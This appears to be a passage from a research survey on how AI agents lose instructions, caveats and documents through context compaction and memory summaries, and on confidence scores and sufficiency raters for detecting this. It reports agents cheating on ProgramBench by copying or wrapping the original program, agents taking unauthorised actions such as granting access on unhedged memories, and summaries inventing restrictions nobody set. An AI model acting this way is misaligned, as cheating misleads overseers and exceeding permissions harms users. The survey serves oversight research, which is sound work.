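An agent can lose its instructions and still do well on standard tests. Salle and colleagues ran agents on long tasks in research, programming and model training, and forced compaction at thresholds from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens. Runs with the GPT models had 15 to 28 compactions each at the lowest threshold and two or fewer at the highest. Scores for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 stayed about the same across thresholds. On one benchmark, however, an older model, GPT-5.3-Codex, scored 0.38 at the lowest threshold and about 0.60 at 260,000 tokens and above.

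The summaries preserved the rules much less well than the scores. In ProgramBench, an agent gets a program that it can run but not read, and has to write its own version. The task has three rules against cheating: the agent must not copy the original, use the internet, or derive its version from the original or wrap it. On average, the first summary left out 0.92 of the three rules, the tenth left out 1.93, and the thirtieth left out 2.65, even though the summary instructions included an explicit request for constraints that should persist. Models differed widely. GPT-5.3-Codex omitted an average of 2.73 rules per summary, while Claude Opus 4.6 omitted 0.51.

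The score doesn't show this because it comes from running the finished program. After each compaction, the agent can reread its code on disk and continue, but the rules were only in the first message. Breaking them might raise the score, since a copied program should pass the tests. In these runs, however, cheating began before the first compaction, so losing the rules can't explain why agents started to cheat.

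Salle and colleagues found the same split in 269 user instructions from 44 real coding sessions. The next summary left out 6.2% of the instructions about what to build, 35.9% of those about how to work, and 36.8% of those about what to leave alone. An agent can often tell from the code which features the user wanted, but not that the user had put a folder off limits.

Overall, those real summaries kept 81% of the instructions, compared with 17% in Wang and colleagues' test. Much of that test used small open models and instructions unrelated to the surrounding text, which a summariser might reasonably treat as stray remarks. The 81% figure is probably the better guide for ordinary coding work, but it still means losing about one instruction in five at a single compaction.

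### Claims that lose their source

A summary can also keep a statement but drop its qualifications. Agents with long-term memory are especially prone to this because their scaffolds turn conversations into short notes for later sessions. Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026) call the result "authority collapse" in *When Memory Becomes Authority*. Suppose an outside document reports that the user lives in Seattle, and the user never confirms it. If the stored note reads "The user lives in Seattle", a later agent can't distinguish it from something the user stated, and may update the user's profile without permission. The claim may be true, but the note no longer gives the agent a reason to check it before acting.

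The researchers wrote 350 pairs of conversations. In each pair, the same claim came once from the user and once from a source that lacked the authority to approve the later action. They tested seven sets of instructions for writing memories, most adapted from existing products, on each of seven models. In 48 of the 49 combinations, some memories recorded a claim as having more authority than its source had. The remaining combination avoided the error only because it stored none of those claims.

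The models stored only 26.0% of the claims from unauthorised sources. About two thirds of those, an average of 17.8% of all the claims, lost their limits. When the instructions required the claim to be stored, 55.8% of all the claims lost their limits. When the instructions also required the note to preserve the speaker, any uncertainty and whether the user had endorsed the claim, the figure fell to 9.9%, with about as many claims stored. Much of the loss therefore comes from scaffolds' instructions. If the loss isn't corrected, it affects what agents do. Agents that received notes without their limits took the unauthorised action 50.3% of the time.

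*Manufactured Confidence* (Kwon, 2026) tested how the wording of a stored memory affects an agent's decisions. Five models decided whether to grant access requests from Alice, whose true clearance was "viewer". When the memory listed her clearance as "admin", all five wrongly granted 81% of the requests. When "probably" was added, the two Claude models granted none and the other three granted 24% to 40%. Naming a source without any hedge made much less difference. This comes close to showing that losing context raises confidence, at least in behaviour, because removing one word made agents act where they would otherwise have held back. It matches the earlier argument that dropping a caveat can restore confidence.

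Two memory products, mem0 and LangMem, removed the hedge in all ten of Kwon's constructed cases. This didn't require an attacker. In some sessions, Alice had lost her admin status. If the session mentioned the change, both products updated their notes and the agent wrongly granted no requests, but if it didn't, the agent wrongly granted 69% of requests with one product and 75% with the other.

Labelling the memory "unverified" reduced the errors but didn't stop them. Agents told to distrust the memory referred every request to a person, even when the memory was correct. When they could check a reliable staff directory, the three models tested made the right decision every time. Kwon built these scenarios by hand, with only a few cases each, and made the memory the only basis for a decision, so the percentages wouldn't apply in other settings.

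Summaries can also introduce rules that nobody set. In *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?*, Chu (2026) had two open models write summaries so that another agent could take over the work. At least 1.2% of one model's summaries and 2.4% of the other's contained restrictions that the record didn't support. Unsupported permissions appeared in at least 0.1% and 1.3%, respectively. There was only weak evidence that the invented restrictions changed what the next agent did. Such inventions seem much rarer than omissions, so the 26 false verdicts in 35 summaries of the Pi session probably arose because that history was so misleading without the reasoning.

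Repeatedly rewriting a memory can make it worse. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026), agents that kept condensing their experience into notes sometimes did worse than agents with no memory.

### Why lost facts are easier to notice

Models sometimes report that information is missing after compaction. In *Facts as First-Class Objects*, Zahn and Chana (2026) gave Claude 2,000 invented facts about drugs, such as how strongly a numbered compound binds to a numbered target. Claude then compressed them into a summary about one thirty-seventh as long. Asked about 20 of the facts, it gave the right answer for eight and correctly reported that it didn't have the information for the other 12.

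The sample is so small that a model that invented answers for one lost fact in five would still have about a 7% chance of getting through all twelve without inventing any. The 40% accuracy may not be typical either, since apparently the same model got nothing right at milder compression in another of the paper's tests. The paper gives only accuracy for that test, which covered four models, so we can't tell whether the others also reported lost facts as missing.

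In the same paper, Zahn and Chana report a very different result for project decisions. They placed 20 unusual decisions in a long conversation, such as a limit of seven retries instead of the usual three. The share that survived was 91% after one round of compaction, 62% after two, and 46% after three. They report that the model carried on with ordinary defaults without mentioning the missing decisions. They describe the model as fully confident, but they measured how many decisions survived, not its confidence.

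One difference is whether someone asks for the missing information. A question about a compound's binding strength names the missing item and implies that there is an answer, so the model can look for it and find nothing. Nobody asks an agent whether there is a rule against deleting emails when it decides to delete one. Similarly, a model that doesn't have the retry limit the team agreed on can report that it has no record of it if a user asks, but if it is simply writing code that needs a limit, it will probably set the limit to three.

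Defaults matter for the same reason. An agent can fall back on the usual number of retries in software, or assume that an inbox clean-up ends with deletions, as it usually does, but an invented compound has no usual binding strength. A lost doubt is even harder to notice, because "Alice is an admin" is a complete sentence with no sign that it once included "probably".

A result from Tirmazi and colleagues suggests that naming the item isn't always enough. They gave Anthropic's compaction service a list of 15,000 items and told it that every later question would be whether a given item was on the list. After compaction, the error rate was close to that of random guessing. An item missing from the summary might never have been on the list, so "no" was a reasonable answer, whereas the drug questions implied that a value existed.

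This explanation fits the results, but none of these studies tested it directly. If it is right, scaffolds could make lost rules easier to notice by prompting agents with questions that those rules would answer. For example, before an agent deletes anything, the scaffold could prompt it to quote what the user has said about deletions. If the agent's summary had dropped the instruction, the agent would then have a specific gap to report, as Claude did with the missing drug facts.

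## Confidence scores computed from the agent's answers

Testing an agent on rules it may have lost works only if someone can predict which rules will matter. A more general approach is to compute a confidence score from the agent's answers and check whether it changes when context is lost. The score can come from token probabilities, agreement among repeated answers, or a numerical confidence rating that the model is prompted to give.

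### Token probabilities

Let x be everything in the model's context, including the question, and let P(r | x) be the probability of a response r, the product of its tokens' probabilities. Predictive entropy measures how spread out the possible responses are. To estimate it, we sample B responses and average the negative logarithms of their probabilities:

PE(x) = −(1/B) Σ ln P(r_b | x).

Predictive entropy is 0.11 if every sampled response has a probability of 0.9, and 2.30 if each has a probability of 0.1. Some researchers correct for length and also weight the tokens, so that "30" counts for more than "the" in "The notice period is 30 days."

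An overseer can't always get these probabilities. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (Matsnev, 2026) says that most commercial interfaces don't provide them.

### Agreement among samples

The alternative is to ask the same question several times and compare the answers. Suppose the contract in the subscription example has failed to load, and the model gives the notice period ten times.

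| Meaning | Wordings | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | "30 days" (3), "thirty days" (2), "30 days' notice" (1) | 0.6 |
| 60 days | "60 days" (2), "sixty days" (1) | 0.3 |
| 90 days | "90 days" (1) | 0.1 |

The simplest score is the share of the most common meaning, 0.6. Semantic entropy uses all the shares:

SE = −Σ p(c) log₂ p(c) = 0.442 + 0.521 + 0.332 = 1.295 bits,

where p(c) is the share of answers with meaning c. Counting the six wordings as six different answers would give 2.45 bits, but the extra uncertainty would only be about phrasing. A smaller language model usually does the grouping, by checking whether two answers imply each other.

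The eigenvalue score needs only a similarity rating for each pair of answers. If W is the table of ratings and D holds the total of each row on its diagonal, the score is

U = Σ max(0, 1 − λ_k),

where the λ_k are the eigenvalues of I − D^(−1/2) W D^(−1/2). When answers with the same meaning have a similarity of 1 and all others 0, the score is simply the number of meanings. It is 3 in this example and would be 1 if all ten answers agreed. Real ratings fall in between, so the score is a smoothed count. It takes little notice of how the answers divide among the meanings. A split of eight, one and one would also score 3, while its semantic entropy would be only 0.92 bits.

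Sampling gets expensive for agents. Taking ten samples at each of 50 steps means 500 model calls.

### Stated confidence

A model can state its confidence as a number next to its answer or in a second reply. The model generates this number as text, which depends on the context x and usually on the answer r. In a variant, the model judges whether its own answer is true or false, and the score is the probability it assigns to the token "True".

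A written confidence score takes at most one extra call and works with any interface, so Matsnev considers it the most practical kind of score for agents that run on commercial models.

All these scores depend on x. If a document is missing from x, the scores measure the model's answers given what remains, and no term in the formulas represents what x should have contained. Suppose the scaffold loads another supplier's contract, which gives a notice period of 60 days. All ten answers may then be "60 days", with a semantic entropy of 0 and an eigenvalue score of 1. The scores would correctly measure the model's consistency, but the answer would be wrong for the user.

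### How a document should affect a score

*Why Uncertainty Estimation Methods Fall Short in RAG* (Soudani, Kanoulas and Hasibi, 2025) sets out five axioms for how a model's uncertainty should change when it receives a document. The axioms compare the model's answers before and after it reads the document, and they assume that the document is true and doesn't contradict itself. The table applies them to a question about the name of Manchester United's stadium, Old Trafford.

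| Axiom | Answer before → after | Document supports | Uncertainty should |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positively consistent | Old Trafford → Old Trafford | Old Trafford | Fall |
| Negatively consistent | Wembley → Wembley | Old Trafford | Rise |
| Positively changed | Wembley → Old Trafford | Old Trafford | Fall |
| Negatively changed | Old Trafford → Wembley | Old Trafford | Rise |
| Neutrally consistent | Old Trafford → Old Trafford | Neither (unrelated) | Stay about the same |

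They tested seven scores on two models, Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, with about 3,000 questions from each of three question sets. When the document confirmed or corrected the answer, the scores mostly fell, as they should. But they also usually fell when they should have risen. When Llama 2 used an ordinary retriever on PopQA, the eigenvalue score rose on only 7% of the questions where the model kept a wrong answer and 21% of those where it switched from a right answer to a wrong one.

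On the questions where retrieval made Llama 2 switch to a wrong answer, its average eigenvalue score fell from 2.56 to 1.41, meaning its answers agreed with each other more. Confidence rose while accuracy fell, though the cause was an added document rather than a lost one. Predictive entropy did better on TriviaQA, another question set, where it rose from 0.89 to 1.36 in the same situation.

For these results, the questions were sorted by comparing the answers with a reference answer, without checking what each document supported, so some of the documents may have been irrelevant. When Soudani and colleagues repeated the analysis with a language model checking the documents, the scores again failed both requirements for a rise.

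### Good documents and junk

They also measured average uncertainty with no document, with a random document from the collection, and with a document chosen for its relevance.

| Model, questions and score | No document | Irrelevant | Relevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, PopQA, semantic entropy | 5.66 | 3.73 | 3.26 |
| Mistral, PopQA, eigenvalue score | 4.18 | 1.08 | 1.08 |
| Llama 2, PopQA, semantic entropy | 4.86 | 4.37 | 3.19 |
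| Llama 2, PopQA, eigenvalue score | 4.25 | 2.28 | 1.17 |
| Mistral, TriviaQA, semantic entropy | 4.29 | 4.27 | 3.67 |
| Mistral, TriviaQA, eigenvalue score | 2.04 | 1.65 | 1.41 |

(The semantic entropies come from a different formula, which averages −log P(c) over the meanings without weighting by their shares. They can exceed 3.32 bits, the maximum for ten samples under the usual formula, so they are comparable only with each other.)

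Soudani and colleagues conclude that adding any document lowers measured uncertainty, even an irrelevant one that doesn't improve accuracy. For Mistral on PopQA, the irrelevant document lowered semantic entropy by 80% as much as the relevant one did, and lowered the eigenvalue score by just as much. An overseer watching the eigenvalue score would easily notice if the agent lost every document, because the answers would go from about one meaning to about four. But the score wouldn't reveal that an irrelevant document had replaced the relevant one, because it would stay at 1.08.

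The swap is sometimes easier to detect. It roughly doubled Llama 2's eigenvalue score on PopQA. On TriviaQA, an irrelevant document raised predictive entropy above its level with no document, from 1.14 to 1.42 in Llama 2 and from 0.96 to 1.08 in Mistral. But a random document is about the least relevant document a search could return. Related documents that lack the answer might be harder to detect, since models are more likely to mistake their contents for an answer.

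Only the prompts with a document included an instruction to answer in at most ten tokens. Short answers have less room to vary, so this limit may explain part of the drop relative to the condition with no document. The comparison between irrelevant and relevant documents doesn't have this problem, because both conditions used the same instruction.

In the results for the fifth axiom, uncertainty often rose on questions where an irrelevant document left the answer unchanged. Llama 2's semantic entropy rose on all three question sets, for example from 3.90 to 4.32 on PopQA. Mistral's barely changed on PopQA (3.98 to 4.02), so the large fall in its overall average must come from questions where the irrelevant document changed its answer.

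One possible explanation is that Mistral often replied that the document didn't contain the answer. Ten such replies would agree perfectly, so they would count as certainty in the score. If that happened, part of the apparent overconfidence is Mistral correctly declining to answer. An overseer should exclude such replies before measuring agreement.

Both models are old and small, and Soudani and colleagues chose them because the papers that introduced the scores had used them. The sizes of these effects may not carry over to current models. One score's behaviour also doesn't predict another's. In the tests by Zhou and colleagues, irrelevant documents improved the calibration of stated confidence but mostly worsened that of sampling scores.

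### Counting the answers that remain plausible

A newer test found a score that responds better to junk, though partly because of how the researchers set up the test. *URAG* (Nguyen, Dang and colleagues, 2026) turned eight sets of tasks into multiple-choice questions and applied conformal prediction, which keeps every option the model can't rule out. The uncertainty score is the number of options kept.

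In its simplest form, the method gives each option a score of 1 − p, where p is the model's probability for that option. It then uses questions with known answers to choose a threshold q, so that the right option scores at most q about 90% of the time. For a new question, it keeps every option that scores at most q. If q is 0.8 and the probabilities are 0.55, 0.30, 0.10 and 0.05, it keeps the first two.

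The researchers averaged the results of this method and a related one. The table shows accuracy and the average number of options kept for Llama 3.1 8B with a basic RAG pipeline. For the last column, they added ten irrelevant documents to the ten that the search returned.

| Task | No retrieval | Normal retrieval | Irrelevant documents added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching descriptions to code changes | 21%, 4.64 | 76%, 2.46 | 22%, 4.47 |
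| Checking facts in dialogue | 47%, 2.55 | 72%, 2.05 | 47%, 2.36 |
| Completing short programs | 88%, 1.66 | 86%, 1.69 | 85%, 1.64 |

On the code-change task, junk documents cancelled almost all the benefit of retrieval, and the model kept nearly as many options as it did without documents. On the dialogue task, accuracy was 47% both with junk documents and with no retrieval, but the model kept fewer options with junk, which made it look somewhat surer than it should have been.

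The threshold probably accounts for much of this good response, because it depends on how often the model errs on the calibration questions. In a separate test, Nguyen, Dang and colleagues replaced the relevant documents with medical ones for the calibration questions too, so the threshold could adjust to the damage. In the runs with added junk, the sets still contained the right answer about 90% of the time when accuracy was only 22%, which suggests that the threshold adjusted there too. If an overseer sets the threshold while search is working and the search then breaks, the threshold will stay the same and the 90% guarantee will no longer apply.

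Confidence scores in a model's context can also mislead it. The researchers showed the model its confidence in each option from an earlier attempt, but swapped the highest score with a lower one. Accuracy with basic RAG fell from 76% to 67% on code changes and from 40% to 29% on olympiad maths. With the true scores, accuracy was 73% on code changes and 39% on olympiad maths. An agent that stores confidence scores in its history could also lose accuracy if a summary gets one wrong.

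### Estimates of success on whole tasks

Agents need a score for a whole task as well as for single answers. In the coding study described earlier, Kaddour and colleagues had three models estimate the chance of success on 100 tasks before the work began, at three points during it, and after seeing the finished code change. The same model did the work and made the estimates.

| Model | True success rate | Before | 25% done | 50% done | 75% done | After |
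|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 67% | 63% | 47% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 87% | 80% | 67% | 77% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 58% | 37% | 17% | 61% |

When shown the finished work, Gemini 3 Pro predicted a 77% success rate, but the true rate was 22%. Before there was any work to inspect, it had predicted 99%. Claude's estimate was also slightly higher beforehand, while GPT's was slightly lower. Two of the three models were therefore more confident when they had less information. The comparison is loose, because predicting whether an agent will succeed is a different task from judging a particular code change.

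The earlier estimates were slightly better at separating successes from failures. AUROC was 0.62 before the work and 0.58 after it for GPT, 0.53 and 0.51 for Gemini, and 0.64 and 0.55 for Claude. None of these differences is statistically significant, and even the highest AUROC, 0.64, is poor. But the pattern is surprising, since the later estimates were based on the same task description plus the finished code.

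Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking result anchors the reviewer. In one task, an agent had to add a dark-mode setting to a web browser. The estimated chance of success was 45% beforehand, mainly because the agent didn't know the exact name of a setting and had no reference to look it up in. The agent then wrote a code change that was coherent but failed. With that change to review, the estimate rose to 82%, although the agent still had no reference.

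A drop in confidence during a task doesn't reliably signal failure either. Confidence fell in 71% of tasks with GPT and 97% with Claude, but by about as much when the agent succeeded as when it failed.

Comparing different models' predictions didn't help much. Before the work began, all three models made the same prediction of success or failure on 87% of tasks, and only 13% of those shared predictions were right. When asked to look for bugs in the finished code, the models agreed on only 44% of tasks, but 38% of the shared predictions were right. Models can therefore agree because they are all too optimistic, just as samples can agree because they share an error.

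### Combining the steps

Another approach is to collect a confidence score at every step and combine the scores. Suppose an agent reports 0.95, 0.95, 0.60, 0.90 and 0.95 over five steps, and a file fails to load at the third.

| Method | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Last step | c_T | 0.95 |
| Average | (1/T) Σ c_t | 0.87 |
| Minimum | min c_t | 0.60 |
| Product | Π c_t | 0.46 |
| Geometric mean | (Π c_t)^(1/T) | 0.86 |

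The last step's confidence score doesn't show the failure at all, and both kinds of average barely show it. The minimum does, but only if the agent lowered its confidence when the file failed to load.

The product shrinks with every step, whatever happens in that step. If confidence stays at 0.9, the product is 0.35 after ten steps and 0.04 after 30. Failed runs are often long because the agent keeps trying, so a low product can predict failure just because the run was long. Matsnev tested this with GPT-5.1 by replacing the agent's stated confidences with random numbers, and then with a score of 1 divided by the number of steps. The table gives the range of AUROC across three ways of prompting the agent.

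| Tasks | Real confidences | Random numbers | 1 / number of steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household simulation (ALFWorld) | 0.90–0.96 | 0.92–0.94 | 0.96–0.99 |
| Online shopping (WebShop) | 0.78–0.88 | 0.71–0.81 | 0.74–0.84 |
| Copies of real websites (REAL) | 0.46–0.66 | 0.40–0.54 | 0.38–0.53 |

An AUROC of 0.96 looks excellent, but on the household tasks the step count alone does at least as well. The real confidences add a little on the shopping tasks. On the website tasks, they were useful with only one of the three prompts. (The paper's formula is the geometric mean, which would remove most of the effect of length. Random numbers combined that way could hardly reach 0.92, so the reported scores were probably plain products.)

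A long run may still be a useful warning, since an agent that has lost a file may take unnecessary steps. But run length wouldn't reveal the problem when an agent confidently uses the wrong file and finishes in a few steps.

Calibration was also poor. GPT-5.1's confidence at the last step was too high with all three prompts on all five sets of tasks, with an expected calibration error (ECE) between 0.24 and 0.66.

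### A separate score for missing information

A single confidence score can't show whether an agent doubts its next action or lacks part of the request. Matsnev therefore had agents report both their confidence in the action and a rating from 0 to 1 of how incomplete the request was. If the incompleteness rating was 0.5 or higher, the agent had to ask the user for clarification. This rating comes closer to measuring lost context than the other scores do, because it concerns the input instead of the answer.

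To test it, Matsnev removed details from half of the tasks. In the household simulation, GPT-5.1 asked for clarification in 48% of the incomplete tasks, and 94% of its requests were justified. In the shopping tasks, it asked in only about a tenth of the incomplete ones, and 27% of its requests were justified. The kind of missing detail may explain the difference. An instruction to put a mug "somewhere" plainly lacks a destination, but a request for a shirt under a certain price looks complete even without the colour. Not every model has this weakness, since GLM-4.7 asked in 83% of the incomplete shopping tasks.

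The extra rating may slightly lower the agent's success rate. Across five models and five sets of tasks, the success rate averaged 27.0% with the rating and 28.6% with the simplest confidence prompt. Matsnev found runs in which the agent spent most of its reasoning on whether the request was complete.

### Tools that raise or lower confidence

The effect of losing a tool may depend on what the tool does. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026) reports that access to web search made agents more overconfident, both with prompting alone and with reinforcement learning. Code interpreters, which run a program and return the result, reduced overconfidence. The paper attributes the difference to noisy search results, which can inflate certainty, and to the definite feedback from running code. If this is right, an agent that loses its code interpreter may become more overconfident because it no longer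 gets that feedback on its mistakes.

Search doesn't always have this effect. *TimeSeek* (2026), a test of forecasting agents, found that search consistently helped with questions on economics and sport but was often neutral or harmful for politics and for science and technology. It also cites a 2025 study by Lacombe and colleagues in which search improved calibration on general questions. Neither *The Confidence Dichotomy* nor *TimeSeek* shows what happens when a working search tool starts returning junk.

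Data can also lose its information while the file looks intact. In *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science*, Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues (2026) gave 11 datasets, each with a yes-or-no question, to an agent running GPT-5.2-Codex. They also gave it copies with every column shuffled separately. The copies contained the same values but no real relationships between columns, so they couldn't support a "yes". The agent still sometimes reported a strong relationship, either because it misread a significance test or ran several tests and relied on the most favourable one.

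A second agent reviewed each analysis and estimated how many of 100 reasonable repeats would give a more positive answer. Rewolinski and colleagues compared these estimates with the actual repeats. The rank correlation, where 1 is a perfect match, was 0.34 with the real data and 0.18 with the shuffled data, which contained nothing to find.

### Which scores respond to which loss

The table combines these results with those from earlier sections. None of the studies computed a score both before and after compaction, so the entry for a dropped caveat is a prediction, based on the argument that losing a reason for doubt restores confidence.

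| What is lost | Token probabilities and agreement | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Every document | Uncertainty clearly rises, except where the model consistently guesses the same answer | Fell by about 5 points in a medical test |
| A relevant document, replaced by an irrelevant one | Uncertainty usually rises, but how much depends on the model, the questions and the score, and Mistral's eigenvalue score on PopQA didn't move; conformal sets widen after recalibration | No consistent pattern |
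| A true document, replaced by a false one | Probabilities tend to stay high if the model adopts the false answer | Little reason to expect a fall; it stayed level even with true and false passages together |
| A caveat, dropped from a summary | Untested, but uncertainty should fall | Untested, but confidence should rise |
| Part of the user's request | Untested | A separate rating of the request catches some gaps, mostly obvious ones |

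## Tests of whether context is present and used

The scores in the last section come from a model's answers, so they can't show that the scaffold loaded the wrong supplier's contract. An overseer can instead test the context, its effect on the answer, or the model's internal activity as it reads.

| Test | What it needs | What it returns | Extra work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency rating | The question and the context | Whether the context supports a definite answer | A call to another model |
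| With-and-without comparison | The model, the question, the context and the answer | How much the context changed the answer | At least one more run of the model |
| Internal measures | The model's activations or attention | A score for missing or unused context | Very little, but the overseer needs access to the model's internals |

### Is the context enough?

The sufficiency figures reported earlier came from a rater built by Joren and colleagues. The rater gives Gemini 1.5 Pro a question, its context, a definition of sufficient context and one worked example, and the model returns a yes or no. The prompt doesn't include the right answer or the response under review.

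People labelled 115 question-context pairs to check the rater. The researchers made the pairs difficult on purpose, so an insufficient context often mentioned the person or thing the question was about. In the table, precision is the share of contexts the method rated sufficient that people also labelled sufficient, and recall is the share of contexts people labelled sufficient that the method also rated sufficient.

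| Method | Needs the right answer | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro with one example | No | 93.0% | 93.5% | 93.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro without the example | No | 87.0% | 88.5% | 87.1% |
| FLAMe, a smaller rating model | No | 87.8% | 85.3% | 93.5% |
| A model that checks whether the context implies the answer | Yes | 82.6% | 93.8% | 72.6% |
| A text search for the answer | Yes | 80.9% | 87.0% | 75.8% |

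An accuracy of 93% means eight errors in 115, and with so small a sample the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 87% to 96%. FLAMe is cheaper but can read only 1,600 tokens at a time, so the researchers split each context into chunks and counted it as sufficient if any one chunk was. This method can miss an answer that combines facts from two chunks.

The rater can give a better verdict because context has been lost. When two documents give different drug doses, as in the earlier example, it should answer "no". If the scaffold then loses one of them, the rater should answer "yes".

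A rater also needs a question to judge the context against. If a summary has dropped the rule against deleting emails, the context may still look sufficient for the task "clean up the inbox".

### Raters on newer models

*Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence* (Chen, Hua and Xiao, 2026) gave the same rating prompt a harder test, in which each comparison paired a sufficient context with an insufficient one from the same underlying example. Pairwise accuracy is how often a method scores the sufficient context higher, with ties counting as half, so chance is 0.5. The table gives results over six datasets.

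| Method | Average | Weakest dataset | Typical time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joren's prompt, GPT-6 Luna | 0.784 | 0.676 | One call to OpenAI |
| Joren's prompt, a model with 1.5 billion parameters | 0.540 | 0.514 | 5.6 seconds |
| Semantic entropy, same small model | 0.562 | 0.505 | 0.5 seconds |
| RINSE | 0.837 | 0.684 | 0.04 seconds |

GPT-6 Luna gave both sides the same label in 26% to 57% of pairs, depending on the dataset, so it can have gotten at most about 9% backwards on average. A rater that returned a score instead of a yes or no might therefore do better. The small model was close to chance, so the prompt works only with a capable model.

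Chen and colleagues' method, RINSE, adds up three scores. The first measures whether the passages cover each part of the question, and the second measures whether any passage contains text that looks like an answer. The third comes from the internal state of a small model after it has read the question and the five best passages together. RINSE also corrects for the number of passages, since the raw scores rise as passages are added.

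Many tests of this kind are too easy. On a version of SQuAD with unanswerable questions, counting how many of a question's words appear in the passage separated answerable questions from questions unrelated to the passage with a pairwise accuracy of 0.993. Accuracy fell to 0.573 when people had written the unanswerable questions to fit the passage. A rater that does well on randomly mismatched documents may therefore have learned only to detect a change of subject.

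Four methods that judge a generated answer scored between 0.503 and 0.520 on questions about invented news, which no model could have memorised, while RINSE scored 0.773. The generator was a small model, but the result fits the earlier finding that agreement and probability can stay high when the needed document is missing.

RINSE did less well as a gate in front of 12 open models. It reduced the share of insufficient contexts on which the models answered from 63.6% to 51.1%, and the share of sufficient ones from 86.1% to 78.3%. It therefore stopped about a fifth of the unsupported answers and lost about an eleventh of the supported ones. The judge in *S2G-RAG* (2026), a system that keeps searching until it has enough evidence, is more likely to reject a sufficient context than to accept an insufficient one. On HotpotQA, it called 31.6% of sufficient contexts insufficient and had a false-positive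 rate of 6.4%. Rejecting sufficient contexts leads to extra searches, which is often better than a wrong answer.

### Testing the final prompt

A rater should read exactly what the model will read. *Recall Is Not Enough* (2026) examined HotpotQA questions for which the search had found every necessary paragraph. In 27% of them, the scaffold dropped the answer while fitting the text into the prompt. The model's responses scored 0.61 for overlap with the correct answer when that answer was still in the prompt and 0.20 when it wasn't. A check of the search results alone would have missed every case in which the answer was dropped.

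Testing with retrieval scores takes less work, because nobody has to read the documents. *Your Retriever Already Knows* (2026) notes that earlier work found substantial information in these scores but didn't compare them with a language model that reads the text. *Towards Dependable Retrieval-Augmented Generation Using Factual Confidence Prediction* (Geissler, Carella and colleagues, 2026) used conformal prediction to set a cutoff that a correct passage should pass 90% of the time.

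The guarantee depends on the search finding the correct passage, so the test is least reliable where the search is failing. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, 91.1% of questions had at least one passage above the cutoff, close to the target. On two sets of financial questions, only 75.8% and 61.4% did. Removing passages below the cutoff raised the consistency of answers from 53.0% to 59.5% on one dataset, but lowered it from 65.3% to 49.7% on one of the financial sets.

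### Combining sufficiency with confidence

To avoid discarding the right answers that models give from memory, Joren and colleagues combined sufficiency with the model's confidence in its own answer.

1. FLAMe labels the context as sufficient or insufficient.
2. The model rates its answer. Open models generate 20 answers and judge correctness five times. Commercial models, which cost more to query, state probabilities for their two most likely answers.
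3. A logistic regression, fitted to questions with known answers, turns the label and the rating into a predicted chance of error.
4. The system abstains if that chance is above a threshold. Raising the threshold increases coverage, the share of questions answered, but usually lowers accuracy.

With invented weights, the chance that an answer is right might be

P(right) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = −2 + 3 × confidence + 1.5 × sufficient,

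and "sufficient" is 1 or 0. At a confidence of 0.80, the chance is 87% with a sufficient context and 60% without one. If the system requires 70%, it answers only in the first case. At a confidence of 0.97, it would answer even with an insufficient context, since the chance is 71%. This lets the model use what it remembers, but it also lets through a guess about a missing contract if the model is sure enough.

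Combining the sufficiency label with confidence improved accuracy among answered questions by 2 to 10 percentage points over confidence alone. The gain exceeded 10 points for Gemma 2 27B on HotpotQA when it answered only its highest-confidence questions. Gemini 1.5 Pro gained over 5 points on the same dataset when it answered about 70% of the questions. Gemma gained nothing on Musique, where its overall accuracy was only 18.4% and the regression gave the sufficiency label no weight. With so many wrong answers, its confidence already identified most of the predictable errors.

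### Passages that help a particular model

A passage can be sufficient for a careful reader and still not help a given model. Perez-Beltrachini and Lapata (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification in Retrieval Augmented Question Answering*, trained a small model to predict this. They first gave the main model one passage at a time and measured the utility of each as

v = (a + e) / 2,

where a is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if not, and e is the degree to which the passage supported the answer. A right answer with a support score of 0.9 gives a utility of 0.95, and a wrong one with a support score of 0.4 gives 0.20. The small model then learned to predict which passages would score higher. In use, it reads the question with each passage separately, and the highest predicted utility becomes the confidence score for the whole answer.

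The table gives the AUROC for separating right from wrong answers. P(True), the model's true-or-false judgement of its own answer, needed ten sampled answers and a prompt with 20 worked examples.

| Model and questions | Semantic entropy | P(True) | Passage utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, Natural Questions | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| Gemma 2 9B, PopQA | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| Gemma 2 9B, RefuNQ | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.81 |
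| Llama 3.1 8B, TriviaQA | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, RefuNQ | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.82 |

The predictor's biggest advantage was on RefuNQ, which includes questions about things that don't exist. However, Perez-Beltrachini and Lapata counted refusals as wrong answers, so some of the success may come from predicting when a model would correctly refuse. The predictor also needs new training for each model and type of question. Taking the single best passage suits short factual questions, but a question that needs two documents may have no passage that is useful alone.

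### Does the answer depend on the context?

A context can be sufficient without affecting the answer. To test this, an overseer can run the same answer through the model twice, with and without the documents, and compare the probabilities at each token. One measure of the difference is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL = Σ P_with(v) × ln(P_with(v) / P_without(v)),

where the sum covers every possible next token v. It is zero if the documents make no difference. Suppose the contract gives a notice period of 60 days, and the model is about to write the number.

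| Next token | With the contract | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| "60" | 0.95 | 0.15 |
| "30" | 0.04 | 0.60 |
| Anything else | 0.01 | 0.25 |

If we treat "anything else" as one token, the divergence is 1.75 − 0.11 − 0.03 = 1.61. The next word, "days", is almost certain in both runs, so its divergence is close to zero. Soudani and colleagues turn each divergence into a 1 or a 0 and measure dependence by the share of 1s. "60 days" would score 0.5, although its only informative token came entirely from the contract.

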